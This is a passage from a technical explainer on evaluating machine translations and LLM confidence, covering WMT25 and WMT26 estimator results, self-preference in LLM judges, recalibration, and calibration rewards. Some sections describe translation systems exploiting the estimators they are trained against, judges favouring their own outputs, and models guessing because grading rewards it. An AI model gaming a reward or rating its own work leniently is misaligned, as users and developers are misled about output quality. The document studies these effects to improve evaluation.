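| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Baseline that sees only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
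| Baseline that sees only the source | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

General models were the best at ranking systems, and they did it without references. The leaders on individual segments were simple measures that need a reference. YiSi-1 compares the meanings of words in the translation and the reference, and chrF counts the character sequences they share. The best reference-free entry on segments, GEMBA-v2, came eleventh. As far as the organisers could establish, all ten estimators ahead of it used references, so the English speaker, who has no reference, can't use them.

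COMETKiwi's result is the most worrying for anyone who uses it as an off-the-shelf estimator. At the system level, it barely outperformed the baseline that uses only the source text and so cannot distinguish between systems.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 could rank systems well partly because errors on individual segments average out. The segment-level measure probably also makes them look weaker than they are. The source-only baseline can earn points only on ties, so its score of 0.193 means that graders recorded a tie in about 19% of pairs. An estimator that picked a winner at random for every pair and never predicted a tie would get half of the other 81% right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored lower than that, although it was one of the best at ranking systems.

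The likely cause is ties. General models often reuse a few round numbers, as they do when stating confidence. If Claude 4 gives two translations 85 and graders slightly prefer one, it gets no credit, and tie calibration can add ties but can't break them. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176, about what an estimator would get by giving nearly every translation the same score. The small gaps between its average scores also suggest many ties. When its averages for two systems differed by only 0.37 points, there was an 80% chance that graders would see a significant difference, whereas GPT-4.1 needed a gap of 6.1 points.

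The trained estimators give fine-grained scores, so coarse scoring doesn't explain why chrF beat them. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and don't settle on a cause, but they suspect that harder and longer texts, fewer segments, and a wider range of languages and quality contributed. Changing the system-level measure made almost no difference.

### What a reference adds

Two participants entered versions of their systems with and without references, which allows a fairer estimate of how much a reference helps. The reference raised segment-level accuracy from 0.524 to 0.539 for MetricX-25, and from 0.499 to 0.549 for TASER, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A reference therefore helps, but a good estimator loses only a few percentage points of accuracy without one.

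Reference-based metrics also depend on the quality of the reference. Graders scored the professional translations used as references along with the machine translations, and did not always prefer them. In English to Russian, the professional translation ranked between ninth and eleventh out of 19. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the reference ranked first with pairs in which it ranked lower. In the pairs with weaker references, system-level accuracy was 0.152 lower for chrF but only 0.030 lower for GPT-4.1, which did not use the references. Several smaller general models were more accurate in the pairs with weaker references than in the other pairs.

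### Judging a translation without seeing the source

The baseline that is given only the translation helps check whether the competition rewards faithfulness. Without the source text, it can't measure how faithful a translation is, so if it scores well, the competition is rewarding something else.

On the two language pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai, the baseline that did not see the source had a segment accuracy of 0.492, compared with 0.512 for GEMBA-v2, 0.514 for MetricX-25 and 0.528 for the best entry. Of the 36 estimators that saw the source and submitted scores for these pairs, 22 scored lower than the baseline, including COMETKiwi and Claude 4. Estimators that saw the source had a clearer advantage in ranking systems, where GEMBA-v2 scored 0.764 and the baseline 0.593.

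A score of 0.492 is still far better than chance, which would be about 0.33 here because graders' scores tied more often. So the translation alone contains a lot of information about its quality. Broken grammar, repetition and text in the wrong language are visible without the source. In Maasai, graders frequently marked the whole segment as an error, often because the system had invented the text.

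But a reader of the language would notice these failures anyway. If the Spanish leaflet reads perfectly but tells people to keep their windows closed when the English tells them to open them, only a comparison with the source can reveal the error. Some WMT25 participants built test sets to expose estimators' weaknesses, and Lavie and colleagues report from these that estimators can still give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. They also report systematic gender bias and erratic scores for very poor or unusual output. Tests of an estimator should therefore include some fluent translations of the wrong sentence.

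### Detecting catastrophic translations

The WMT25 analysis most relevant to the English speaker tested whether an estimator can detect a translation that has failed completely. Lavie and colleagues counted a translation as catastrophic if a human grader had given it fewer than 10 points out of 100. For each estimator, they chose the score threshold that gave the highest F1, which combines precision and recall. They did the same with another human grader's scores.

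| F1 for catastrophic translations | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human grader | 98% | 78% | 86% | 24% | 46% | 13% |
| Best estimator for that language | 84% | 67% | 74% | 23% | 54% | 16% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 19% | 49% | 16% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 25% | 29% | 13% | 47% | 14% |
| Baseline that sees only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% | 14% | 26% | 13% |

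The best estimator differs from column to column, and a developer has to choose one before knowing the results. Claude 4 had the best average, although it had done very poorly on segments. GEMBA-v2, the best reference-free entry on segments, had a much worse average. Ranking estimators by pairwise accuracy can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong one for withholding bad translations.

The 84% for Arabic is less impressive than it looks. If a share $r$ of the translations is catastrophic, flagging all of them gives a precision of $r$ and a recall of 1, so

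$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The source-only baseline and 18 real estimators, including GEMBA-v2, all scored 76%. We would expect this if the best threshold for all of them was to flag every translation, which would mean that about 61% of the Arabic translations were catastrophic. Claude 4 scored hardly better, at 77%.

The lowest F1 of any estimator in Serbian was 7%. By the same reasoning, flagging every translation couldn't have scored more than that, so at most about 4% of the translations were catastrophic. GPT-4.1's 74% in Serbian is therefore a much better result than 84% in Arabic, and GPT-4.1 achieved it without reference translations. But if its precision and recall were equal, it would still have missed about one catastrophic translation in four.

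Most of these failures came from output in the wrong language or variety. Systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Even the automatic measures that the organisers used to choose systems for human grading had not detected the problem.

A few lines of code that count Cyrillic letters would catch the Serbian error, and a language identification program would probably catch some of the others. A developer should run these checks before any estimator. These translations also may not all have been catastrophic for readers. Many Egyptians can read Modern Standard Arabic and most Serbians can read both alphabets, so some of the lowest scores may reflect a failure to follow instructions more than a loss of meaning.

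For Icelandic and Russian, the human grader did no better than the best estimator, and for Estonian the difference was one percentage point. The human grader's F1 in Russian was 13%, which means that two people hardly agreed on which translations deserved fewer than 10 points. An estimator can't reliably predict a label that another grader wouldn't assign, so matching the human grader in these languages doesn't show that machines have reached a high standard.

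All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Lavie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same translations they tested on. A developer would have to set a threshold using older translations, and it might not suit new ones.

### Finding the errors in a translation

Estimators do even worse when they have to mark the errors. Every participant in WMT25's error-span task used a language model. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports a character-level F1 of 9% to 13% for the best entries, compared with 47% for a human. Estimators got half credit when they found an error but misjudged its severity.

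WMT's graders miss many errors that more careful translators find, and an estimator that flags one of these loses precision because the graders didn't mark it. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* tested xCOMET-XXL and a version of GEMBA that uses GPT-4o against several sets of human marks. The two systems covered 81% to 85% of the errors that WMT's graders had marked, but only 33% to 44% of those that professionals found with a more careful procedure. Coverage ignores false alarms, so a system can raise it by flagging more text, which may be why these figures look so much better than an F1 of 13%.

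The graders' imperfect marks don't fully explain the low F1, because the human who reached 47% was scored against the same marks. Machine-marked errors may still help someone who reads both languages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites an experiment in which graders who saw automatic suggestions marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without them. Some of the extra marks may be suggestions that the graders accepted too readily. The English speaker can't check the suggestions without reading the other language.

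### When translation systems train against the estimator

Developers also use estimators to improve translation systems. A system can produce several translations and keep the one with the highest score, or the developer can use the score as a reward in training. Either way, the score becomes a less reliable estimate of the final translation's quality.

Suppose a system writes $n$ translations of equal quality, and an estimator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The system keeps the highest-scoring translation, which is the one with the most favorable error, so its score is too high by an average of about 6 points if $n$ is 2, 15 points if $n$ is 10 and 25 points if $n$ is 100. Real candidates do differ in quality, so choosing among them usually helps, but the winning score is still too high on average. Training on the score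 can do more damage, because the system can learn to produce whatever the estimator overrates.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic rankings might favour systems that choose among candidates in this way. Lavie and colleagues looked for this effect by repeating their system-level analysis with only the systems unlikely to have trained against an estimator, mainly general language models and public translation services.

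| System-level accuracy | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| MetricX-25-QE | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Trained estimators, which developers usually optimize their systems for, became more accurate, while chrF and GPT-4.1 barely changed. The baseline that takes only the translation as input improved most, although developers have little reason to optimize for it. It uses the same kind of network as COMET-22 and was also trained on WMT grades, so it probably has similar weaknesses. If so, switching to another estimator from the same family gives little protection against them.

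The comparison isn't perfect, because removing systems changes the test in other ways. Command R7B, a small general model, lost 0.09. But the pattern across the COMET family is hard to explain without tuning. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a translation system with any measure used in its training. Likewise, if a developer has used an estimator to pick the translation, the quality estimate that users see should come from a different estimator, preferably of a different kind.

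Tencent's latest translation models may offer a small example of a judge favoring a model developed with it. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TransRubric, a prompted judge intended both to measure progress and to guide development. The paper compares the largest of these models with Qwen3.8-Max on five groups of language pairs from FLORES-200, a standard test set. Tencent's model scored higher on TransRubric in four of the five groups, but Qwen3.8-Max scored higher on GEMBA in all five. The differences are under two points, and the paper doesn't report using TransRubric as a training reward, so the two judges may disagree for some other reason.

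### WMT26: better scores and a test for error-free segments

WMT26 covered 21 language pairs, with new ones such as English to Northern Sámi and to Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. References now came from corrected machine translations or from synthetic text, and human graders used contrastive ESA. Zheng and colleagues reproduce the official results of the score-prediction task for eight priority pairs:

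| Estimator | Uses a reference | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| gemba-poly, using Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Prompted general models had trailed at scoring segments a year earlier, but they now led on both measures without using a reference. An English speaker without a reference translation no longer has to rely on a weaker kind of estimator. Better models are probably part of the reason, since gemba-poly, which uses a model from 2024, scored well below chrF.

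The new segment measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson, probably helped too. It takes pairs of translations from the same grading screen and correlates the differences in the estimator's scores with the differences in the graders' scores. Small differences in the graders' scores now matter little, so an estimator is barely penalized for giving two similar translations the same score. The new kind of reference may also have hurt chrF and COMET-22. The segment figures for the two years are therefore not comparable.

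A correlation of 0.736 means that the estimator's score differences account for slightly more than half of the variation in the graders' differences ($0.736^2 = 0.54$). This is strong, given how much graders disagree. But the measure uses only differences, so an estimator could add 30 points to every score without changing the correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether a translation with a score of 80 is good enough to send.

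Zheng and colleagues also compared TransRubric with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The ten people's scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. Consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because an estimator that always returned 80 wouldn't vary at all. When asked which of two translations was better, TransRubric agreed with the experts' final scores only 59.9% of the time, but the annotators averaged 54.7%. It beat seven of the ten people, even though the experts had produced the final scores by revising the annotators' own.

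WMT26 also introduced the task described earlier, in which systems predict without a reference whether a segment is error-free, meaning that it has a human score of at least 85 and no marked errors. This is much closer to an actual decision about release, because the aim is to identify text that people can publish or read without further checks. Graders also count it as an error if a translation breaks any instructions that came with the source. The organisers rank entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient, with precision and recall as secondary measures. One baseline marks every segment as faulty.

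For a user, the precision of the "error-free" label matters most. A high Matthews coefficient doesn't guarantee high precision, so a developer should check both.

The organisers supplied no task-specific training data. They automatically enter systems from the other tasks, so it is easy to check whether systems that predict scores well also filter well. Garland and Berger built their entry on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. They prompt it for a score without an error list or explanation, and a short program turns the score into a yes or no. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they made a practice set of 2,000 segments and damaged half of them with punctuation errors, missing or extra words and stray source text. Such a set can test whether an estimator detects crude damage, but not whether it detects fluent mistranslations.

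Segment length also complicates the task. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 90% of one-sentence segments would be error-free but only 43% of eight-sentence ones. An estimator could therefore do fairly well by marking short segments as error-free and long ones as faulty, so developers should compare it with a rule that uses only length. They may also want to split long texts before checking them, because a single mistake makes the whole segment count as faulty, and the English speaker can't see which part she could still send.

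## Whether a model judges its own output fairly

With P(True) and verbalized confidence, a model judges its own output, so the developer doesn't need a second model. But the model may be lenient toward its own work, or it may judge the output using the same false information that produced the error. Hiding who wrote the output might remove the leniency, but the model would still rely on that false information.

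### The same answer from the assistant and from the user

Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the user or from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these labels to test for leniency. They placed an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own, whichever way they asked:

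| Extra confidence in the assistant's answer (points) | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Same source of questions, without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Maths word problems | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Multiple choice, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

If the models had been deferring to users, the differences would have gone the other way.

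The remedy is to show the model its own answer as if the user had proposed it. In the multiple-choice test, this cut the average calibration error by 10 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 26 with the verbal scale. A lot of overconfidence remained, however. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked for its confidence, the average total was 198% to 315% when they presented the options as the assistant's answers, and 135% to 243% when they presented them as the user's.

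The multiple-choice test probably overstates how well the remedy works. The researchers tried all four options in both places, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. On easy questions, where models are often underconfident, lowering confidence could make calibration worse. A developer should also check that AUROC doesn't fall.

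The models hadn't chosen most of those options either, so this test measures the effect of the label more than authorship. *Who Flips?* (2026) found a similar effect in seven models. The same counterargument changed a model's answer 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt described that argument as the model's own earlier output.

GPT-5.2 is the only closed model in the experiment, and it took only the multiple-choice test. Its Brier score improved by a statistically clear margin only with the verbal scale. Other companies train their models differently, so the result may not hold for Claude or Gemini, or for later GPT models. The gap can't be predicted from a model's size. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 35 points for a Qwen model less than half as large. All the questions had definite answers, so the experiment doesn't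 show whether the remedy would help with translations.

### Judges and their own translations

*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had people and language models compare pairs of Chinese translations from English and Russian. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 each judged pairs that included a translation by a slightly older model from the same series. Both preferred their own series' translations more often than the human annotators and the other judges did, for faithfulness, fluency and style. About a third of the models' judgments also changed when the researchers swapped the order of two Chinese translations of an English text.

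Leniency can distort results more when the same model also writes the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write source texts, translate all three models' texts and rank the translations. For translation into English from four languages with little training text, each model ranked itself first on average. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked itself than the other two ranked it, on a scale with only three places.

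| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba to English | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| English to Bemba | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Aymara to English | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| English to Aymara | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.07 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between translation directions to the source texts. In languages they handle poorly, models write narrow, repetitive text. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive. Each model's text has its own quirks, which that model may handle better than other models do.

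This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias persisted when people had written the source texts and the models only translated and judged. Each model then ranked its own translations into English 0.30 to 0.44 places too high relative to the other two models, but showed little bias when the translations were from English. A simpler cause, misreading the source, would fit both results. A model that misreads a Bemba word while translating will probably misread it again while judging, but it has no trouble reading an English source.

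*M-GATE* (2026) is consistent with this. Its judges compared an English sentence with an English version produced by translating it into another language and back, so they never had to read the other language. Self-preference was small and came mostly from one of the three judges.

### Preference or quality

A model may rank its own translations first because they are the best, or give them high scores because it scores all translations leniently. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) reports that the judge inside a translation system scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a second judge did, and calls this self-preference. But the gap could also arise because the second judge scores all translations more strictly.

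The same problem affects evidence that models can underrate their own output. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's scores for its own summaries with other models' scores for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than the other models did, and Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower. But a model that gives all summaries low scores would also appear to underrate its own by this measure. *Play Favorites* (2025) used a statistical model designed to separate self-bias from quality, and still found negative self-bias in the small Llama 3 8B and positive self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The direction of self-bias therefore does seem to vary between models.

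Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a subtler objection. Researchers often look at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and count how often the judge prefers it anyway. But a question that a model answers badly is also one that it will probably judge badly, whoever wrote the answers. They therefore replaced the judge's own answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the rival's, the self-preference on one question is

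$$\Delta = s(\text{own losing answer}) - s(\text{another model's losing answer})$$

In German–English translation, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own translations an average probability of 31% when they were worse, but only 3.1 points remained after the correction. The figure fell from 42.4% to 3.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.3% to 8.1 points for Gemma 2 9B. Three other language models decided which translation was better, so these translation figures also depend on their judgment. Over 37,448 comparisons on several tasks, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. More remained in some larger models. For Llama 3.3 70B on multiple-choice questions, 23 of the original 65 points remained.

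The correction shows that much of what researchers had called self-preference is ordinary bad judgment. The reason doesn't matter to someone with a bad translation, because a judge that prefers it 31% of the time is just as wrong either way. Developers choosing an estimator need to compare different judges on the same output, whereas the control keeps the judge the same and varies the author.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 questions from American physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, the bias is

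$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven models rank it 3.5 on average, the bias is 1.5. Because the measure uses ranks, being equally strict with every answer doesn't change a judge's bias.

With the names hidden, all eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the names reduced this bias by 0.09 places. A judge may recognize its own style, prefer wording that it finds probable, or repeat a medical mistake it made when answering. The measure can't separate these causes, and it doesn't establish that the other judges were right, since they were also language models.

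### What a model can know about its own answers

The main argument for self-assessment is that a model has information about its answer that no outsider can get. For example, its activations might differ depending on whether it is remembering or guessing the year a bridge opened.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use self-knowledge to judge their own answers. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were trained to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. This is weak evidence against self-knowledge because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have worked as well as either model. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged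 both models' answers better than Llama did. Qwen's greater accuracy on these questions apparently mattered more than which model had written the answers.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than other models' activations do. The researchers trained one probe on the model's own activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same question, each to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Over whole test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But in factual tests, models succeed and fail on the same questions about 80% of the time, so another model's chance of success is a good predictor of the first model's.

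The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found some self-knowledge, in that a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior better than explanations by models from other families. However, predicting what a model will do is a different task from predicting whether it is right.

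So models do have some private information about their own answers, at least for facts, but it seems modest, and a separate estimator can make up for lacking it by training on past results. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. Its AUROC for Gemma 3 27B's answers was 0.865, compared with 0.707 for P(True). An estimator trained only on Gemma's record reached 0.811, so the other models' records helped. The estimator did less well on new kinds of question.

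### Mistakes that models share

A separate judge helps most if it doesn't make the author's mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. The judge accepts or rejects each answer, and its benefit is

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

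Checking answers raised accuracy least when models checked their own and most when they checked those of another model family. The gain is the difference between the accuracy of the accepted answers and the accuracy of all answers, so if a model is right 60% of the time and 72% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 12 points. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

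The small gain from self-checking may have causes other than leniency. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, so a second check had fewer errors left to find. Also, when a strong model judges models from other families, those models are often weaker, and their answers leave more room for improvement.

Using a judge from a different model family doesn't make its errors independent of those of the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for other features, coming from the same company raised the rate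 of shared wrong answers by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

Models' errors can overlap even more in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

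Checking an answer against a second chatbot still helps. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and that both are right on 70 and both wrong on 10. If they give the same wrong answer to six of those 10, they agree on 76 questions, and about 8% of the agreed answers are wrong, compared with 20% of either chatbot's answers. The 8% would fall to 4.5% if they gave the same wrong answer to only a third of the questions they both missed, and rise to 11% if they did so on 87% of them.

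Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the overlap between models' errors, because they offer few wrong answers to choose from. On Tan and colleagues' free-form questions, the Llama and Qwen models rarely repeated errors on the same questions. Two chatbots could still give the same wrong year for a village bridge if both learned it from the same web page.

### Choosing a judge

The easiest change is to ask for confidence in a new conversation and present the answer as someone else's. This removes the assistant label and any earlier argument for the answer. It is worth trying with any model, but the medical rankings show that a judge can favor its own answers even when nothing identifies them.

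A stronger option is to use a model from another family as the judge. The judge's accuracy matters as well as its independence, because a weak judge can't recognise a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of author model and judge model against known answers. For a release decision, the most useful figure is the share of the author model's wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Before paying for a second model, a developer can compare this share with the share the author model accepts when it judges the same outputs.

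When both models may lack the same fact, the check needs outside information. A search of a local newspaper archive could settle when the bridge opened. For the Spanish leaflet, a short program can compare the numbers in the source and the translation, but it may take a bilingual reader to catch a reversed instruction about opening windows.

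## Recalibrating confidence scores and training models to state better ones

A developer can also keep a poor estimator and correct its numbers. If a chatbot states 90% confidence in many of its answers and about 70% of those are right, the developer can show users 70% wherever the model writes 90%. Recalibration requires little more than a set of checked answers. Training the model to state better numbers takes far more work, but it can improve how answers are ranked by confidence, which recalibration can't.

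### Fitting a correction

Recalibration requires held-out data, meaning answers with known outcomes that were not used to build the estimator. The developer uses these answers to fit a function from raw score to success rate, then applies that function to every new score.

Temperature scaling does this with a single adjustable number, $T$. For a confidence $p$, the corrected confidence $p'$ satisfies

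$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence toward 50%, and a $T$ below 1 pushes it further from 50%. Estimator B, from the earlier example, gave 99% to answers that were right 95% of the time and 80% to answers that were right 45% of the time. With $T = 2$, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, which lowers 99% to 91%, and odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, which lowers 80% to 67%. The Brier score improves from 0.177 to 0.147, and no other $T$ does noticeably better. The second group's confidence is still far too high at 67%, and no $T$ can lower it to 45%, because temperature scaling never moves a confidence across 50%.

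Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score shouldn't mean a lower success rate. It calculates the success rate at each score, and if a score has a lower rate than the score below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined success rate. Suppose answers at 85% were right 62% of the time, and equally many answers at 90% were right 58% of the time. Both scores become 60%. For B, the method finds 95% and 45% exactly, which lowers the Brier score to 0.1275. Because it assumes so little, the method needs more data. B's 45% comes from only 40 answers, so its margin of error is about 15 points either way.

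Neither method can fix a bad ranking. Both preserve order, so a wrong answer with higher raw confidence than a right one stays higher or, at best, ties with it. Recalibration also can't separate answers that share a score. A developer could relabel all of Llama 4 Maverick's many 90s as 70%, but users still wouldn't know which 30% of those answers to distrust.

### When the questions change

A fitted map is accurate only under conditions like those in the data used to fit it. Suppose the chatbot improves until 95% of its answers are right, but B still gives its lower score to 24% of right answers and 88% of wrong ones. Answers with the lower score are now right 84% of the time, but the map still assigns them 45% confidence. The hard-easy effect causes the same problem even when the model doesn't change, because a correction that lowers confidence on hard questions worsens underconfidence on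 easy ones.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested more powerful corrections. One was a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, trained to read each question and the first model's reasoning and predict whether the answer was right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on questions like those in its training data, but 0.24 on six other sets of questions. A probe's error rose from 0.10 to 0.38. The first model's uncorrected stated confidence had an error of 0.37 on the familiar questions and 0.46 on the others. So on unfamiliar questions the second model still helped, though less, and the probe helped only a little. Anyone who recalibrates should refit the map for each kind of question and each new model version, and keep checking a sample of answers after release.

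### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes admits doubt. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

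They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 60% the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should say that it doesn't know. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.)

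*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version published in *Nature*, tests how grading affects a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives approximate results for 4,326 short factual questions, calculated from the published scores.

| | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
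|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gives 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 7 fewer right ones. Most users would probably accept that trade, but GPT-5 would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

Telling the models about the penalty helped somewhat. With a penalty of 1 point per error, stating the rule in the question raised GPT-5's average score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered too often without the safeguard, even when told the rule. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

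The argument proves that guessing improves a model's expected score under ordinary grading, but it doesn't show how much of a released model's overconfidence comes from that incentive. Users also rarely state a threshold, as the *Nature* version acknowledges, so a model that follows stated rules perfectly might still have to work out how cautious to be about a village bridge. Grading affects behaviour much more directly when developers also use it as a training reward.

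### A reward for honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how sure the model sounded.

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer, and they subtract the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome $z$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

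$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer.

Consider a question that the model has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly. The table gives the average reward for three ways of responding.

| | Correctness only | Squared penalty only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, confidence 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
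| Best answer, confidence 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding correctness alone gives the model no reason to state a confidence of 0.6 instead of 1 when its answer has a 60% chance of being correct. Using the squared penalty alone is worse, because stating 0.6 for that answer brings an expected penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is useless but perfectly calibrated and brings no penalty. RLCR combines the two, so the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states that likelihood as its confidence.

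This holds for any question. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. The expected score is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

RLCR and the threshold proposal look different but turn out to be closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales the threshold rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t - 1$. The model states $q$, and the software treats it as abstaining whenever $q$ is below $t$. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

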